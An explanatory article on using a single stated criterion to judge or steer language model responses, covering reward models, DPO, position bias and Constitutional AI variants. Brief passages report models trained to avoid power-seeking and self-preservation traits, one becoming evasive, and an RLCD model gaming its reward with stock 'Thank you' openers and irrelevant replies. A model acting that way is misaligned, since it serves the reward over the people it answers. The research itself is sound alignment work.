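# Judging and Steering Language Model Responses by a Single Stated Criterion

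## What a single-criterion prompt is

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and chat assistants run on one. A single-criterion prompt, or criterion prompt, is an instruction to a language model that names one quality of a response, such as brevity, friendliness or factual accuracy, and mentions no other. People use these prompts for judging and for writing. In judging, the model receives a user's request and two responses to it (a response pair), and picks the response that has more of the named quality. Researchers call a model in this role a judge and its answer a verdict. In writing, the model receives the request and the criterion, and produces a response that has the quality. Changing what a model writes by adding a criterion to its prompt is a form of steering. The wording for the two uses can be almost identical. For example, *Personalized Soups* (Jang,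 Kim and colleagues, 2023) mostly changed only the verb, from "Generate" to "Choose".

The most obvious reason to let a model judge responses is that it costs less than human raters. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten dollars, while the same item from a leading model costs less than one cent. For *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected verdicts on 5,003 pairs, each with one response and one criterion. They report that the whole set cost a little under two dollars with GPT-5.6 Luna and about twenty dollars with Gemini 3.8 Flash, both models from their vendors' cheaper tiers. At these prices, a team can ask about many qualities of the same response, one at a time, which few teams could afford with human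 raters.

When a model is writing a response, a criterion in the prompt is useful because it lets the user say what kind of answer they want. Ordinary training aims at the average taste of the people who supplied the feedback. Jang and colleagues object that individual users differ from that average and from each other, with some wanting a concise, unpretentious answer and others an informative, polite one.

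A criterion also gives a label a meaning. Jang and colleagues suggest that when a rater picks the better of two responses with no quality named (an overall preference), the choice may reflect a sum, r1 + r2 + … + rn, with one term for how informative the response is, another for how kind it is, and so on. The vote shows which total was higher but not the individual terms. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) raises the same worry about medical answers. Even with human experts as raters, fluency, formatting or a confident tone can influence which answer wins, pulling the result away from the clinical standard the raters were supposed to apply. Naming one criterion is meant to fix in advance what the vote is about, but whether votes follow the criterion has to be tested.

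### From a label to a trained model

A preference label records that one response to a request beat another. Developers collect labels in this form because many qualities have no correct answer to check against. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, gives as examples which of two explanations is clearer and which of two tones is kinder. Most people can say which of two replies is kinder, even though few could put a number on the kindness of one. The stored label looks the same whether the rater is a person or a judge model.

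A reward model turns a pile of such labels into a score. It is usually a language model modified to output a single number r for a request and a response, and its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the common way to model pairwise comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

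P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the training labels as probable as possible. Afterwards, the model can score responses that no rater has judged.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the model that writes. The writing model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A penalty, whose strength is conventionally written β, keeps the model close to a frozen copy of its earlier version, called the reference model. Without the penalty, the model could start producing odd text that happens to score well. When a judge model provides the labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The name dates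 from Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI paper, in which a model received a written principle and two responses and chose between them. According to Lambert, the model had to pick the response that was both of higher quality and closer to the principle, so even there the principle was not the only criterion. RLAIF has since become a default method, though Lambert adds that companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

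Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the motive: a reward model is hard to train well, and a bad one damages everything after it. The trick is algebraic, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays it out. For any score r, the best possible writing model under the β penalty has a known form: it gives each response y the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn that equation round and the score becomes

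r(y) = β · log(probability of y under the trained model / probability of y under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the request

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the last term cancels. This leaves a formula for the probability of each label in terms of the writing model itself, which ordinary training can maximize directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms. Developers have since used both methods. Lambert lists the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among those trained with DPO, and Nemotron Nano 3 among those trained with reinforcement learning on preferences.

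Neither route records why a response won. If a judge asked about conciseness actually picks whichever answer has the plainer layout, the reward model or DPO will teach plain layout, and the data will still be labeled "conciseness". Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. This makes the problem worse for AI labels, because random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but the model learns consistent ones.

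### One pair of answers, two winners

RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs for testing reward models, includes a question about why a second batch of pancakes browns much faster. Response A answers in 19 words that the pan is already hot from the first batch. Response B, at 141 words, also mentions the hot pan, adds that leftover batter or oil can contribute, advises the cook to wipe the pan and adjust the heat, and ends with a paragraph on non-stick and cast-iron pans. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave this pair to 21 language models and seven people in *JudgeProfile*, a study of how the models compare responses on 87 separate qualities.

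| Question | 21 models: short answer / long answer / neither | 7 people: short answer / long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more concise? | 18 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 0 |
| Which explains in more depth? | 0 / 21 / 0 | 0 / 7 |
| Which is better overall? | 7 / 14 / 0 | 2 / 5 |

For the single qualities, each model judged the pair in both orders. Its vote counts only if it chose the same response both times, and all other results are recorded as "neither". RewardBench labels the long answer as the better one.

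So the winner depends on the criterion. Counting only the models that chose a side, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the short answer ahead by 2.9 points on conciseness (the logarithm of 18 to 1) and the long answer ahead by 0.7 overall (the logarithm of 14 to 7). The vote on depth is unanimous, so the formula gives no finite gap, but in real training other pairs and limits on the fit would keep the gap finite. Training on the conciseness labels pushes a model towards answers like A, while training on the depth labels pushes it towards answers like the long one.

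Cao and colleagues also stress that their question for each quality was which response has *more* of it, and that having more does not make a response better. This is obvious for harmfulness, which is on their list. Greater depth doesn't help either if the cook has a pan on the stove and wants one sentence. All 21 models found B deeper, but seven of them still chose A overall.

### What isolation requires

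A criterion prompt works fully only if it achieves isolation, meaning that the named quality alone affects the result. For a judge, isolation requires both responsiveness and invariance. Responsiveness is how reliably the verdict changes when the named quality changes, and invariance is how reliably it stays the same when only other qualities change. A judge that always answers "A" is perfectly invariant but not responsive at all. A judge that always picks the response it would have picked without the criterion will look responsive on every pair where the better response also has more of the named quality.

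For a writer, isolation means avoiding side effects, which are changes in qualities other than the one the prompt names. A model asked for a more concise version of the long pancake answer should shorten the text without changing its accuracy, tone or usefulness. Avoiding side effects is not enough, since a model could do that by returning the old text word for word.

Confounders and halo effects can both undermine a judge's invariance. A confounder is a quality that differs between two responses along with the named one, regardless of who rates them. A halo effect occurs in the rater, when a general impression or the view of one quality influences the ratings of others. Psychologists have documented halo effects in people since Edward Thorndike's work of 1920, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite that work among their reasons for making judging one criterion at a time their main method. *Quantifying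 and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes how the effect could arise in a model that scores one response on five qualities, because a single stylistic cue, such as formatting similar to the judge's own, can raise several of the scores together.

The pancake pair has many confounders. More models voted for the long answer than for the short one on 76 of the 87 qualities, including organization (20 to 0), specificity (19 to 0) and rigor (19 to 0). These votes neither prove nor rule out a halo. An answer seven times as long does contain more specifics, and a single sentence has little organization. But a program that only counted words would match the majority vote on conciseness and depth, and would agree with all seven people on both.

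There is some reason to be suspicious about depth in particular. The long answer's last paragraph says that the type of pan affects browning, but the cook presumably used the same pan for both batches, so this can't explain the difference between them. The paragraph adds length and perhaps the appearance of depth, but we can't tell from this pair whether it helped win the votes.

Finding out would take a pair of responses that differ in length but not depth, or in depth but not length. The first kind is easy to make, since repeating the short answer three times in different words makes it longer but no deeper. A depth judge should give no credit for that. Adding depth without adding length is harder, but the short answer leaves a little room for it because it spends much of its length restating the question. "By then the pan has heated through, and leftover oil or batter in it also speeds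 up the browning" is 19 words long, the same as the short answer, and gives two causes instead of one. More depth eventually requires more words, though, and explaining how the leftover oil speeds up the browning would take another clause.

This affects what one can fairly demand of a writer. A model can shorten the long answer by dropping the paragraph on types of pan without losing anything that answers the question. If it drops the leftover batter and oil instead, the explanation gets shallower, a side effect that a better edit would have avoided. If the text has to be cut to ten words, some loss of depth is nearly unavoidable for any model.

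### Narrow and composite criteria

Brevity is about as narrow as a criterion gets. A script can partly check the judge by counting words, 19 against 141. But conciseness ordinarily means using no more words than the content needs, so a long answer to a hard question can be concise. The models' votes show some of this gap between length and conciseness. 20 of the 21 called the long pancake answer more verbose, but only 18 called the short one more concise.

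Rubrics, the lists of criteria that developers now write for grading responses in training, often mix criteria that anyone can verify with criteria that graders must judge for themselves. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its first criterion is that the response names exactly five distinct artifacts, and a later one is that the response uses engaging language that stimulates curiosity.

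Helpfulness is harder still because it combines correctness, depth, length, tone and fit to the person asking, and the word does not fix how much each counts. The long pancake answer is more helpful to a cook who wants to stop the browning, since it includes instructions, but the short one may well be more helpful to someone who is only curious. This also makes it unclear what isolating helpfulness means. If a judge calls the longer answer more helpful, the judge may have been wrongly swayed by its length or may have reasonably counted the extra detail as help. The prompt "choose the more helpful response" does not settle whether the judge made an error. A test of invariance can hold the right things fixed only after someone specifies which qualities belong to helpfulness and which must not count.

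## How a judge labels a response pair by one criterion

To label the two pancake answers for conciseness, a program sends the judge a single prompt containing the cook's question, the criterion ("Choose the response that is more concise"), the two answers marked A and B, and a final line such as "The answer is:". The judge continues the text with a letter, which the program stores with the pair. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the term RLAIF, used this layout, and later prompts differ from it mostly in their details.

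One such detail is which answers the judge may give. In a forced choice, it has to name A or B even if the two responses are equally concise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes how the verdicts on a pair can look decisive even though the same judge gives both responses nearly the same score when it grades each on its own from 1 to 10. Other prompts therefore allow a tie. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses five answers, from "A much better" (+2) through a tie (0) to "B much better" (−2). A finer scale keeps more information, but ordinary Bradley-Terry training requires a winner and a loser, so the developer has to drop the ties or count each as half a win for both responses.

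### Letters and probabilities

A language model first gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software then picks one. Where the developer has access to these probabilities, they make a richer label than the letter. Suppose the judge gives 0.67 to A and 0.30 to B. The remaining 0.03 goes to tokens that don't answer the question, such as "Both". Leaving those out and rescaling gives

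A: 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.30) = 0.69  B: 0.30 / (0.67 + 0.30) = 0.31

These two numbers are a soft label. A hard label would record 1 for A and 0 for B.

The difference matters once a reward model trains on the labels. Write Δ for the gap between its scores for A and B, and σ(Δ) for the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins. For this pair, training tries to minimize

−[0.69 · log σ(Δ) + 0.31 · log σ(−Δ)]

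The minimum is at σ(Δ) = 0.69, a gap of 0.80. With a hard label, the weights are 1 and 0, so a larger gap always fits better, however unsure the judge was. *Constitutional AI* reports much better results with soft labels than with hard ones, and suggests this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. That means answers it assigned 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

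Calibration suffers when the judge writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has usually named a winner before it gives its letter answer, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 even for a hard case. *Constitutional AI* dealt with this crudely by clamping every probability above 60% to 60% and every one below 40% to 40%. This limited the target score gap for any single label to 0.41. A looser clamp at 20% and 80% helped slightly and the tight one helped more, while models trained without any clamp learned to give more extreme responses. Developers can also sample several lines of reasoning about the same pair and average the resulting probabilities. In the paper's tests of judging accuracy, averaging five samples brought a small further gain.

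### Swapping the order

A judge's label also depends on which response comes first. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) states that an unbiased judge should satisfy P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a), where P(a, b) is the probability that the judge picks a over b when the prompt shows a first. Checking this requires a second call with the responses swapped.

Suppose the short pancake answer gets the 0.69 from above when it is in slot A, but only 0.45 when it is in slot B. If we count only the letter the judge favors, it answered "A" both times, so it picked a different response each time. Developers have several ways to turn the two scores into a label.

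| Rule | Label for the short answer | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One call, order drawn at random | 0.69 or 0.45 | One call, but each label keeps the effect of its slot |
| Two calls, average them | 0.57 | Twice the calls |
| Two calls, discard the pair if the letters disagree | None | Twice the calls, and the pair |
| Two calls, record a tie if the letters disagree | 0.50 | Twice the calls, and any slight real leaning |

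*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) averaged the judge's results across both orderings of the response pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, recommends recording a tie when the two orderings produce different verdicts. A similar rule produced the "neither" votes in the pancake table.

*The Format is the Filter* shows the effect of averaging most clearly, by treating a verdict as the sum of a preference q, which travels with the response, and a slot bias b, which stays with slot A. The first order gives q + b and the reversed order gives −q + b, so half the difference is q and half the sum is b. The paper applies this method to its five-step verdicts, with the caveat that it treats the steps as equally spaced and can go wrong near the ends of the scale. The same calculation works on log-odds. In the example, slot A gets log-odds of 0.80 in the first call (0.69 against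 0.31) and 0.20 in the second (0.55 against 0.45). That makes q = 0.30 and b = 0.50, so the slot affected this judge's verdicts more than the answers did. A preference of 0.30 corresponds to a probability of 0.57, the same as the average in the table.

Discarding pairs that fail the order swap can remove much of the data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran three small or cheap judges on 1,120 pairs in both orders. The verdict failed to reverse properly on 76.2% of the pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Discarding them would leave about 270, 620 and 840 pairs. *DIAL* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so the discarded pairs would not be a random sample. If close pairs fail the swap more often, the remaining labels make the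 responses look more clearly different than they were.

No single correction for position bias works for all judges, because some favor the first response and others the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined the verdicts that changed when the order was swapped on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such verdicts. It picked the second summary in both orders in 794 of them, and the first in both orders in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 favoring the second position and 38 the first. In *The Format is the Filter*, a Nemotron judge strongly favored the first position. It's also unclear how much better models reduce the bias. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found it worse in smaller judges, but *The Format is the Filter* could not distinguish its DeepSeek and Qwen judges on position bias, and notes that three judges are too few to establish a trend.

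Swapping removes only the effect of position, so a judge that favors long answers will still favor them in both slots. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a related limit in a setting where the judge picks a score from a list and the researchers rotate the list. Balancing the order removed the position effect by construction, but it detectably improved agreement with human raters over a fixed order in only 8 of 12 comparisons. The other four were inconclusive.

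### Principles drawn at random

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) describes a way to label responses for harmlessness without human raters. A model generated two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful output, and a judge compared them by one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The judge was a pretrained model with no further training in following instructions, so its prompt began with a few solved comparisons, called few-shot examples, to show it the task. The resulting labels and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness were used to train a single preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model.

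Each comparison therefore involved one principle, but the preference model learned from all 16, with roughly 11,000 comparisons for each. *Constitutional AI* found that this made the model's behavior notably more robust than using the same principle throughout, presumably because each wording has quirks and mixing them averages the quirks out. The drawback is that one score now covers all 16 principles. That's tolerable when they all concern harmlessness, but if the principles were brevity and friendliness, drawing between them at random would produce a score that didn't measure either one separately. The individual principles were also broad. One of them covers both which response is less harmful and which one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

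Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, aimed the method at narrower targets. They chose five traits that an assistant might express: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire for self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and an insistence on having an identity of its own. The method has five steps:

1. Write, or generate with a model, many questions that test for a trait.
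2. Generate two responses to each question.
3. Show the judge the question, the pair and a principle for that trait, and store the normalized probabilities of A and B as the label.
4. Train a preference model on the labels.
5. Train an assistant by reinforcement learning against the preference model.

For each trait, they wrote four principles and drew one at random for each comparison. This keeps the benefit of varied wording without changing the trait being judged. However, they pooled the labels for all five traits to train one preference model, so its score doesn't show which trait a response exhibits.

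Kundu and colleagues tested this trait model on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items, in which one answer expressed a trait and the other did not. The model gave the harmless answer the higher score significantly more often than preference models trained on human labels for helpfulness, or for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Training on response pairs from a model with 6.4 billion parameters produced a better preference model than training on pairs from models with 22 or 175 billion. They suspect that the smaller model's responses were more varied. That explanation would make sense for any criterion, because a judge has little basis for choosing between two responses that have the same amount of the quality.

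Kundu and colleagues compared narrow principles with general ones by keeping the same questions, response pairs and judge, and replacing only the trait principles with nine general ones about what is good for humanity. The narrow principles did somewhat better on average on the trait tests. The general principles did worst on self-identity, where the resulting model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, with chance at 50%. But the general principles did better on ordinary harm, both on 500 pairs for which four crowdworkers had agreed which response was less harmful and on 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A narrow principle thus produced a score that was better on its own subject and worse on neighboring ones, which is desirable for isolating a single criterion.

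Kundu and colleagues also found a drawback to the general principles. An assistant trained against a preference model that had been trained only on good-for-humanity labels started evading questions after about 250 steps. A second assistant, whose preference model had also been trained on human helpfulness labels, did not become evasive, and crowdworkers rated it nearly as harmless as an assistant trained with the 2022 principles.

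In these experiments the general principles worked only at 175 billion parameters, and most of the narrower traits also needed that size. That finding is now out of date, since Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model with eight billion parameters, followed a stated principle on 90% of a small hand-written test in the work described next, though the task was easier.

### What the wording changes

For a label that should track one quality, it is safer to ask a judge "Which response is more concise?" than "Which response is better at conciseness?" The word "better" invites the judge to consider how much conciseness is desirable as well as how much each response has, so the judge could reasonably reject an answer that is so short it omits the point. Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose method is described below, ask which option "exhibits MORE of this quality" (capitals in the original). The preference for "more"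 here is based on the meaning of the words, since neither they nor the *C3AI* study tested the two phrasings against each other.

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence on positive and negative phrasing. It collected 185 principles from Anthropic's lists, members of the public and psychological research on values, and put them all in the form "Choose the response that...". Llama-3-8B then applied every principle to 1,800 conversations for which people had already chosen the response they preferred, with the two responses in random order. The resulting 333,000 verdicts matched the human choice 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Averages for individual principles ranged from 51.1%, for one about not forming relationships with users, to 62.5%, for one about caring for those close to you.

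Positively framed principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", had 1.27 times the odds of matching people's choices compared with negatively framed ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as 27% more likely, but 27% is the increase in odds, not probability. Near the average match rate of 57.8%, the difference is roughly six percentage points. Principles about lasting traits ("be a reliable assistant") had 0.95 times the odds of principles about behavior ("provide a reliable response"), a difference of about one percentage point.

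These numbers don't isolate the effect of wording. The researchers sorted existing principles into positive and negative instead of writing each one both ways, so the two groups also differ in subject. Several of the cautious principles, such as those against giving financial or medical advice, have little bearing on which of two chat responses people like. The judgments were also scored against people's overall preferences, so a judge that correctly picks the less aggressive of two responses gets no credit if the person preferred the other one for its content.

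Kyrychenko and colleagues separately checked whether the judge followed the principles. They wrote 50 examples by hand, covering ten principles in total. Each example had one response that fitted its principle and one that didn't, and the judge saw the pair in both orders. It picked the fitting response in 90.0% of the 100 prompts. They then paired each example with the other nine principles, and the judge still picked the same response in 77.1% of those 900 prompts. They attribute this mostly to overlap, because many principles also apply to questions written for others. But a judge that usually picked the better response regardless of the principle would produce the same pattern.

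The advantage of positive phrasing did not carry over to training. Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on labels made with Anthropic's 58 principles, then had Llama-3-8B compare its responses with those of the original model, one principle at a time. The fine-tuned model did best on mostly negative principles, winning 62.7% of comparisons on non-aggression, and did poorly on several positive ones, winning 25.7% on being friendly. However, its lowest win rate, 23.3%, was on a negatively framed principle about ethical sensitivity. Across all 58 principles it won only 45.5% of comparisons, so by Llama-3-8B's judgments, the training did not improve how well the model followed the principles on average.

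The examples in the prompt are also part of its wording. Kyrychenko and colleagues used the same three throughout. In one, a user feels down and wants to stay home, and the principle favors the response that encourages people to go to work. The example's solution picks the response that urges the user to go, although many readers would find the other one kinder. This shows that the judge should follow the stated criterion even when it conflicts with ordinary taste, which an example whose better answer also fit the criterion would not show. *Constitutional AI* reports, based only on reading samples, that rewriting the principles themselves to discourage overreacting or accusatory responses seemed to improve the trained model.

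### From verdicts to a score for each response

The Bradley-Terry model can place all the responses on one scale, given enough verdicts on different pairs. Suppose four judges compare three responses for conciseness, and they prefer X to Y by three votes to one and Y to Z by the same margin. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of log 3, about 1.1, so X scores about 2.2 higher than Z. The model then predicts that X would beat Z 90% of the time, although no judge has compared them.

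Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, do this separately for each quality, which they call a dimension. They want to explain people's choices among moral dilemmas, movies, wines and language model responses using named dimensions, so they need a score for every option on every dimension. The judge, Qwen3-32B, sees the dimension's name, a description of its low and high ends, and an example for each end. These give the judge a common standard for what counts as a little or a lot of the quality. For conciseness, the low end is "Wordy" and the high end is "Concise", described as direct, to the point and free of unnecessary details. A description can widen a criterion as well as clarify it, as this one does by including directness, which Cao and colleagues list as a separate quality.

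The judge writes a few sentences comparing the options and then answers A, B or "negligible", the last for a difference too small to matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues collect about 30 judgments per option on each dimension, put every pair to the judge in both orders, and keep only the verdicts that agree. The scores s are those that minimize

sum over judged pairs (i, j) of −log σ((2y − 1) · (s_i − s_j))

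where y is 1 if option i has more of the quality, 0 if option j has more, and ½ for "negligible". If i wins, the term shrinks as s_i rises above s_j, and if j wins it shrinks as s_j rises above s_i. For a tie the factor 2y − 1 is zero. As printed, then, the formula gives a tie the same constant cost whatever the scores are, so ties have no influence on the result. A tie that pulls the two scores together needs the form used for soft labels above, with weights of ½ and ½.

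Such a pull would be useful because the scores have no finite values when a judge never contradicts itself, as happened with the unanimous vote on depth for the pancake answers. Contradictions and ties keep the scores finite, but discarding the order-inconsistent verdicts removes some of the contradictions. A small penalty on large scores also keeps them finite, but the gaps between scores then partly reflect the penalty, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the gaps.

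Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a variant in which the judge gives each option a whole number from 0 to 5. It needs one call per option and dimension instead of about 30. For their set of 50 language model responses, that is 50 calls per dimension instead of 1,500. The judge can mark a dimension as "not applicable" only in this variant. In the pairwise version, "negligible" has to cover both two equally funny responses and two responses for which humor is irrelevant. They still preferred pairwise judging because it consistently gave better ratings and is less affected by drift in the judge's standard for a "3" over the collection.

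It is less clear whether the scores capture what people mean by each dimension. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on movies, models restricted to the named dimensions predicted held-out choices 8.1 and 6.8 percentage points better, respectively, than models restricted to the same number of random directions. This supports the scores only indirectly, and Wojtowicz and colleagues ran no such experiment for language model responses. The dimensions for those responses also overlapped more than the dimensions in the other three domains. On a measure of independence where 1 means that a dimension is unrelated to the others, they averaged 0.54, against 0.84 to 0.90 in the other domains, and conciseness scored 0.47. The judge may have failed to separate similar qualities, or the qualities may really occur together in these responses. With only 50 responses, part of the overlap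 could also be due to chance.

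## How a criterion steers what a model writes

The simplest way to steer a model is to add the criterion to its prompt. It can go next to the user's request or in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see. This changes nothing inside the model, only the probabilities of the responses it might give. Write x for the request, c for the criterion and y for the response. Without the criterion, the model samples from π(y | x), and with it from π(y | x, c). The second distribution, like the first, is a product over tokens:

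π(y | x, c) = π(y₁ | x, c) · π(y₂ | x, c, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, c, y₁ … y_{T−1})

Small changes in the probability of each token compound over an answer. If the criterion makes each token of a 20-token answer 10% more probable, the whole answer becomes 6.7 times as probable.

Bayes' theorem gives another view of the same change:

π(y | x, c) / π(y | x) = p(c | x, y) / p(c | x)

The left side is how much the criterion raises the probability of a response. The right side is how much more strongly that response suggests the criterion than the request alone does. To the extent that a model's probabilities follow this equation, a prompt for conciseness favors the kind of text that usually goes with the word "concise". That text is short, but it may also be blunter or plainer, which is one way side effects can arise.

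Simply stating criteria in the prompt sometimes has little effect. *Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the responses of seven open models with and without a set of general principles in the prompt, such as avoiding factual errors and declining risky requests. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful. For Vicuna-7B, it preferred the prompted response in 31% of cases and the unprompted one in 16%, and called the rest ties. For the much larger Qwen-72B-Chat, the figures were 16% and 15%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to larger models being more robust. The principles also asked for things that a well-trained assistant does anyway, so a criterion like conciseness, which departs from a model's usual habits, could have a much larger effect.

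### Two prompts instead of a judge

Steering can also produce preference labels without a judge. A program prompts a model for one response that has the quality and one that lacks it, then records the first as the winner. For the pancake question, the program would use one prompt to request a concise answer and another to request a wordy one, then label the first answer "more concise" without checking either.

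Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *RLCD* as Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation. They used LLaMA base models, which continue text but are not trained to follow instructions, so they wrote the criterion as a description of the next speaker. For helpfulness, one prompt opened the assistant's turn with "Assistant (giving a helpful response):", and the contrasting prompt replaced "helpful" with "unhelpful". The assistant's earlier turns carried the opposite description, to sharpen the contrast.

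Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing such a pair of prompts. The first prompt should be more likely than the second to produce the quality, and the two should otherwise look as similar as possible. The second rule guards against confounders, since if one prompt were long and formal and the other short and casual, the responses might differ in formality too. When the rules conflict, Yang and colleagues recommend giving more weight to similarity, because even short descriptions produced enough contrast.

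They tested three kinds of task, each with about 40,000 starting prompts:

- For helpfulness, they used the single pair of descriptions above.
- For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs, modeled on the 16 principles in *Constitutional AI*, and drew one at random each time. Many of these name several qualities, such as "(helpful, honest, inoffensive response)".
- For story outlines, they used three pairs, on interest, form and relevance to the premise. The uninteresting outline, for example, began "Here is a very generic outline".

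Only the helpfulness task used a single criterion throughout, and that criterion is broad. The rest of the pipeline was ordinary RLHF on LLaMA-7B.

### How RLCD compared with a judge

Yang and colleagues compared the resulting model with three others. The first was LLaMA-7B with no further training. The second came from RLAIF, in which LLaMA wrote both responses to the same unmodified prompt and then judged them. The third came from context distillation, which trains a model directly on the responses written under the positive description, without using the negative ones. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B produced the training data, but the model trained on it was always LLaMA-7B.

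People compared 200 response pairs per matchup on an eight-point scale. Yang and colleagues converted their ratings so that the two models' scores add up to 9, which makes 4.5 an even result. GPT-4 compared 1,000 pairs and had to pick a winner. Against RLAIF, RLCD did as follows:

| Task | 7B data: people | 7B data: GPT-4 | 30B data: people | 30B data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.88 | 85.4% | 4.51 | 47.8% |
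| Harmlessness | 5.62 | 84.8% | 4.71 | 60.3% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 | 78.5% | 4.76 | 35.9% |

RLCD had a large lead when the smaller model produced the data, but most of that lead disappeared with the larger model. RLCD clearly beat context distillation on helpfulness at both sizes (5.73 and 5.72), so training on the contrast with unhelpful responses seems to have added something that good examples alone did not. On harmlessness, people saw almost no difference between RLCD and context distillation at 7B (4.51).

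The raters' questions were close to the criteria used for steering. For helpfulness, GPT-4 was asked which response was more helpful. For harmlessness, it was asked which was "more socially acceptable, ethical, or inoffensive", a near paraphrase of the descriptions used for steering. The question for outlines listed structure, relevance and interest together. Human raters answered similar questions, so the results don't rest on a judge model alone. GPT-4 and the human raters typically agreed on 60% to 80% of pairs.

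These ratings can show that the trained model improved on the criterion, but not what else changed. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the untrained model answered "An alkaline battery." The RLCD model wrote a paragraph about the light bulb, the phonograph and much else. Yang and colleagues present this as the more comprehensive answer. It is, but it is also many times longer and wrongly credits Edison with the video camera.

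To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the labels, Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting responses but had LLaMA relabel them as a judge. With LLaMA-7B, the labels assigned from the prompts gave much better results than the judge's labels, winning 86.3% of GPT-4's comparisons on helpfulness. With LLaMA-30B, they won only 47.3% on helpfulness and 36.4% on outlines, but 54.6% on harmlessness. LLaMA-7B was better at writing two different responses than at telling them apart. One suggested reason is that a small judge asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one.

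RLCD's advantage in 2023 therefore came largely from the weakness of the judges available then. Judges have since improved a lot, as the previous section described, which weakens the case for skipping them. Contrasting prompts can still be useful for making pairs that clearly differ, if a judge then checks the labels.

### When the assigned label is wrong

An assigned label is wrong when the response written for the quality has less of it than the response written against it. This happens more often when the prompts change the amount of the quality only slightly compared with how much it varies between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the amount is normally distributed under each prompt, with the same standard deviation. If the two averages are two standard deviations apart, about 8% of the labels are wrong. If they are one standard deviation apart, 24% are wrong, and if the prompts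 have no effect, half are wrong.

Randomly chosen examples in *RLCD* include some doubtful labels. One user asked how to vandalize a mailbox. When prompted with the harmless description, LLaMA-30B replied that there were lots of ways it could help, though it couldn't give specific advice. When prompted with the harmful description, it wrote a muddled reply that called the wish unethical and illegal and gave no instructions. The method still labeled the first reply as better. In another pair, a user asked why the coldest weeks come after the winter solstice. The "harmless" response claimed to be tired from a night shift, and the "harmful" one made a confused statement about the solstice. Neither response is harmful, so a careful judge could have called a tie, but the method doesn't allow ties.

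Labels made this way are also hard labels, since the response to the positive prompt gets a full win every time. Yang and colleagues tested whether hard labels alone explained RLCD's lead by giving the 7B version of RLAIF hard labels too. RLCD still won 87.5% of GPT-4's comparisons on helpfulness.

Current chat models could introduce another kind of error, because developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A prompt for a harmful response may produce a refusal instead. That refusal would be at least as harmless as the response to the positive prompt, but it would still be labeled as the worse one.

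A model can learn unwanted habits even from correct labels. In early trials, Yang and colleagues found that the model quickly learned to begin most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", because this was an easy way to raise its reward. To prevent this, they removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts. When they narrowed the descriptions to harmlessness alone, the trained model often gave replies that had nothing to do with the conversation. Such replies are harmless, and nothing in the labels discouraged them.

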